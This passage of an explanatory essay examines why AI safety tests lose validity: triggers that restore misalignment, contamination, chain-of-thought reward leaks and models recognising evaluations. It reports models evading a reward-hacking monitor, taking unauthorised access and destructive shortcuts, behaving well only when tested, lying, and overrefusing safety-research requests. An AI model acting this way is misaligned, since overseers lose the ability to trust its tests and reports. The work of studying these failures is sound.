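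A more playful dataset had the same effect. One-fifth of its recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The cue had brought back broad misbehaviour, since the failures extended beyond recipes.

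Training a model on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. When GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations, misaligned answers fell to about 0.4%, even with the coding instruction. This removed most of the misalignment, though the original model's rate was zero.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't adopt it as its own. Dubiński and colleagues found that this instruction can become a trigger for misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When given the same instruction with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a similar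 test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including step-by-step reasoning in the training data lowered the rate further.

These small fine-tuning experiments don't establish how common such triggers are in released models, but they suggest that anyone who repairs a known fault should test the model in contexts that resemble the data that caused it, which requires knowing what that data was. Activation distance offers little help in finding unknown triggers, because it failed to predict how rewording a prompt or adding a few random tokens would change a model's behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues had more success with a direction fitted to the trained model's own harmful answers, but it can be fitted only after the model has started giving such answers.

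Safety training may depend on context in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model learned to cheat on its tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the model's misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests. The gap between staged and real conversations in OpenAI's two projects could have a similar cause, or it could come from differences between the tests.

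Researchers could test this with the 53 evaluations used for beneficial traits by measuring each evaluation's distance from the trait conversations in the original model, then checking whether the closest ones improved most. They would need to repeat the training and allow for evaluations where the original model already scored near the maximum. Running the same evaluations with cues from the model's other training data, such as coding templates, would also show whether the better behaviour persists in the contexts where its old behaviour is strongest.

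## How does a held-out safety test stop being held out?

Whenever developers rerun an evaluation, they learn something they can use on the next model, so a test can start to shape training even if none of its prompts enter the training data.

### Keeping the version that scores best

The chatbot in the earlier example was trained to refuse privacy-invading requests and tested on fraud, where its violation rate fell 12 points, from 42% to 30%. Suppose the developers train 20 versions with slightly different settings, all with a true violation rate of 30%, and test each on 400 fraud prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 2.3 points.

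The best of 20 independent scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors better than the true rate. The best-scoring version would therefore have a measured violation rate of about 25.7%, and developers who reported only that version would claim a gain of 16.3 points. The transfer ratio would rise from 0.34 to 0.47 by chance alone.

The size of this illusion depends on how many versions the developers try and how many prompts they use. The figures are percentage points of false improvement:

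| Versions tried | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The actual inflation is usually smaller because real versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, just as certified networks chosen by their test scores fail on the same images.

A fresh set of fraud prompts would reveal this kind of luck, but not the effect of selecting among versions that really differ. Suppose the versions' true gains on fraud average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and are unrelated to their gains on harassment. Even with unlimited prompts, the best of 20 on fraud would gain about 17.6 points there but, on average, no more than the other versions on harassment. The improvement on fraud is real, but the developers selected for it, so it no longer indicates how the model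 will do on properties they didn't look at. Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset has this weakness, because honeypot scores guided their choice among many versions.

An experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026 shows how repeated attempts to evade a measurement can make it less reliable. The company uses an automated monitor to search training transcripts for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught so that they looked less suspicious. With one attempt per hack, the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that level. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because the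 company doesn't train against the monitor. But a developer who kept adjusting the training until the monitor stopped flagging hacks would be putting a milder form of the same pressure on it.

### A holdout that can be reused

Statisticians have a partial remedy. Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, put a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out data.
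2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data beyond the fact that the scores agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data.

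Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 examples with random labels, where no classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout to help pick 500 of 10,000 meaningless attributes got an apparent accuracy of 63%. When the program stood between the analyst and the holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. The amount of data needed grows very slowly with the number of questions asked, but it grows faster, roughly as the square root, with the number of times the program detects overfitting.

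The method assumes that the training and held-out data come from the same source, so that a gap between the scores indicates overfitting. Scores on privacy and fraud differ for other reasons, so almost every query would use up some of the budget. To avoid this, the developers would have to split the fraud test itself into an open half and a locked half.

With 400 prompts in each half, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points. Chance alone would often push the difference past a threshold low enough to catch the 4.3-point illusion. The developers would need about 4,200 prompts in each half to use a threshold of 2 points with a standard error of 1, and more to allow for the added noise, but HarmBench has only 400 text prompts.

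Even then, developers can see from the open half that the test is about fraud. The locked half stops them from fitting its prompts, but they can still train for the property. They could instead use one held-out property to choose the version and report its result on another that nobody has examined, which would take fewer resources and be better in this respect.

### The test gets published

Once a test is public, copies and discussions of it spread across the web, the source of much of the next model's training text. Publishers often mark a dataset with a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find the files and leave them out. Anthropic uses these strings to exclude public alignment datasets from training. The strings don't help with a news story that paraphrases the test, and a model may be able to recognise a honeypot from its plot alone.

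A leak can affect a model even when it barely changes the model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues put a single copy of a mathematics test into the training text of small models. Almost all of the models then predicted the test's text better than the study's extrapolation for unlimited training on clean text. But with ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than with none. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

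Safety tests may be easier to memorise than mathematics tests because a refusal is often only a sentence or two. When Schaeffer and colleagues made word choices more random, accuracy fell by about 45% on short memorised solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Answers can also reach a model during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions that a model could find while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp measures capability, but a safety test that gives a model web access has the same problem, and cleaning the training data doesn't solve it.

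### One generator for training and testing

Developers often have language models write both their training scenarios and their tests. If the same model writes both from similar instructions, the scenarios may share unintended patterns, such as a secret conveniently revealed in the third email. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a model trained on such scenarios might learn to tell them apart from real use. The model could then behave well whenever it notices the generator's style.

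For Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training. It describes a separation into three parts:

| Part | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Audits, and monitoring of training and real use | Finding problems |
| Validation | A simple evaluation that recreates one problem | Comparing possible fixes |
| Training | Data from a third source | Applying the fix |

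In one example the company gives, Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company's engineers traced the refusals to stylistic features of the prompts and to an imbalance between existing datasets. Refusals fell after they corrected the imbalance. They hadn't trained Claude on any AI safety research requests, so such training couldn't have caused the drop.

Anthropic handled a more serious problem in a similar way. In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training environments that penalise this behaviour, but didn't model them on the internal settings where it had appeared or adjust them against any evaluation. Anthropic argues that if later versions behave better in those settings, the improvement must come from generalisation.

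This is much stricter than training on look-alikes, but the test still influences training. An audit finds a problem, engineers fix it, and the next audit shows whether the fix worked. After enough rounds, the training methods that remain are the ones that pass the audit. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent iteration can cause overfitting without direct contamination, and says it tries to limit this by finding the root cause of a problem before applying a fix. It left some issues alone, including whistleblowing, because it hadn't studied their causes well enough. It judges the overall risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment evaluations to be low.

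### When the model's reasoning became a training target

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It is good evidence only if training doesn't reward the model for how the reasoning looks. If a model loses reward for writing down a bad intention, it may learn to leave the intention out and act on it anyway.

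Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research notes that Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller leak near the end of its training, and that Anthropic had exposed reasoning when training Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear.

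Later checks found more leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August report, quotes revised figures of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and under 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. These count only leaked episodes that went into training, which may explain why Mythos Preview's figure fell. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more sources of leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

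Sources disagree about how much damage this did. In April, Anthropic said the error might have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it, but that it was uncertain. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially reduced how well monitors could use Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Redwood Research agrees that the reasoning deserves less trust, but its researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that other features of Anthropic's training do more to keep bad intentions out of Claude's reasoning than these accidents did. Redwood also notes that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on readable reasoning in its case that the models were safe.

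Redwood Research thinks a simple audit would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one, though the person checking has to know what to look for. For a leak affecting 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only 1%. An automated check can cover far more cases by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes.

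OpenAI built a system to scan its training runs for a similar fault and found it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. In the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task). OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and that its score for how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. It also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that score.

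The reviewer says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the disclosure. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these checks to detect. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and lost reward each time, that would be only 15 trajectories in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) But if the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer suggests is possible, those trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general monitoring score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

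OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, and nearly all of them had more affected samples than the released models did. The experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Rare admissions of bad intent might respond to training at a different rate, so the reviewer recommends testing them directly.

### Models that know they are being tested

Models now commonly recognize tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

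A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's documents on Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test, and a judge scores whether this shaped a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't measure how much the behaviour changed or whether it got better or worse.

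A more direct test is to tell the model that it is being tested. In a quick and admittedly tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a honeypot saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, a more restricted release of the same model as Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used only one environment, chosen because it had produced the most telling change in earlier tests. On the rest of a honeypot benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, and it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

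By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions from real use. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but stating a purpose for the test shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

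The two results may be compatible. The line added to Fable's prompt announced a test and hinted that it measured behaviour, so the model had some idea of what a good score required. If so, it is more useful for evaluators to ask whether a model knows what the test rewards, which it could learn from training on similar scenarios.

There is still little evidence that such training is the main cause of recognition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's frequent suspicion of tests could come from training on scenarios that resemble them or from web pages about the blackmail study. The evidence from o3 and o4-mini is clearer, because after training against covert action, both models mentioned more often that they were being evaluated. But that training also taught them to reason about a written specification, which might make them more likely to comment on their situation.

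Models may also become better at recognising tests because they are more capable, not because their training overlaps with the tests. OpenAI observes that models seem to become more aware of their situation as their capabilities grow. And if Anthropic kept to the practice it described for Mythos Preview, near-clones of the tests can't explain the rise from 32% to 43% among its later models. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same dilemmas, using versions written by the test's generator for one copy and versions written by people or an unrelated generator for the other. If only the first copy became better at recognising the test, overlap would be the cause. Researchers would also need to show both copies records of real use, to check that they can tell the test from real use and don't suspect everything of being a test.

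Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it believes the setting is artificial. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examines a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers replayed the situation in simulation, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Good conduct from a model that has recognised the test deserves more suspicion, because the model may behave well only in tests.

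### Keeping the prompts private

The simplest protection is to keep the test prompts secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has 12,000 practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and another 12,000 hidden prompts for official results, according to Ghosh and colleagues' *AILuminate* (2025). Developers of the tested models see neither the hidden prompts nor the models that grade the answers. If a model scored much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the practice prompts or used them to select it.

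Equal scores on the two sets would be less informative than they seem. Both sets cover the same 12 public hazard categories, so a developer can train on thousands of new prompts in each category and do equally well on both. The hidden set protects against item overlap and, because the graders are also secret, some grader overlap, but it doesn't protect against property overlap. To hold out a property, MLCommons would have to keep some of the categories secret, and developers could reasonably object to being graded on rules they had never seen.

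Secrecy also becomes less effective as a test is used. Prompts sent to a model through its developer's servers may end up in the developer's logs, and developers learn from every published score which of their models did best.

### What outside evaluators can check

An outside evaluator can write tests without knowing the training data and has less reason to want a good score. But if the evaluator reports each failure before release and the developer fixes it, the developer has used these tests, too, to build the next version.

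Evaluators also need access to check whether a developer's own tests were independent. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

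The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. With the internal report, they could judge whether the argument was coherent and see examples missing from the public version. To check the claims about contamination, they would have needed to search the training data for the tests and count how many versions of the model had been tested on them.

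METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access mattered. This kind of access would at least make an independent overlap check possible.

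Reviewers can also get developers to disclose more. After Redwood Research said it couldn't judge some of OpenAI's claims about the graded reasoning, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still warned that the evidence wouldn't persuade anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Replacing tests and reporting overlap

Developers can retire a test once it has influenced training and switch to new scenarios, such as those that researchers working with Anthropic published about a year after the blackmail study. New scenarios are most useful when different people write them with different tools, because a new plot from the old generator may be recognisable in the same way.

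Rotating tests makes it harder to track progress over time. If last year's model misbehaved on 20% of the old test and this year's misbehaves on 5% of the new one, the new test may simply be easier. If last year's model is still available, evaluators can run it on the new test too. They can also compare test results with behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, though rare and dangerous situations may never appear in that data.

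Developers could also publish what each test shares with the training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February already included a section arguing that there had been little significant contamination, and its April account gave more detail. A full overlap report would cover:

- whether any training data shares the test's prompts, templates, properties or generator, with the results of searches by wording and by meaning
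- whether the test's grader, or a model trained on its labels, supplied any reward
- how many versions of the model or its training data the developer compared using the test
- when the test became public, and when the training data was collected

Such a report can include only the overlap its writers have found. In April, Anthropic traced the exposed reasoning to three kinds of task, and by August it had found more sources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Reports would be easier to trust if outsiders could draw their own random samples from the training records. These samples would probably reveal an error affecting 8% of episodes but could easily miss one affecting a few in ten thousand.
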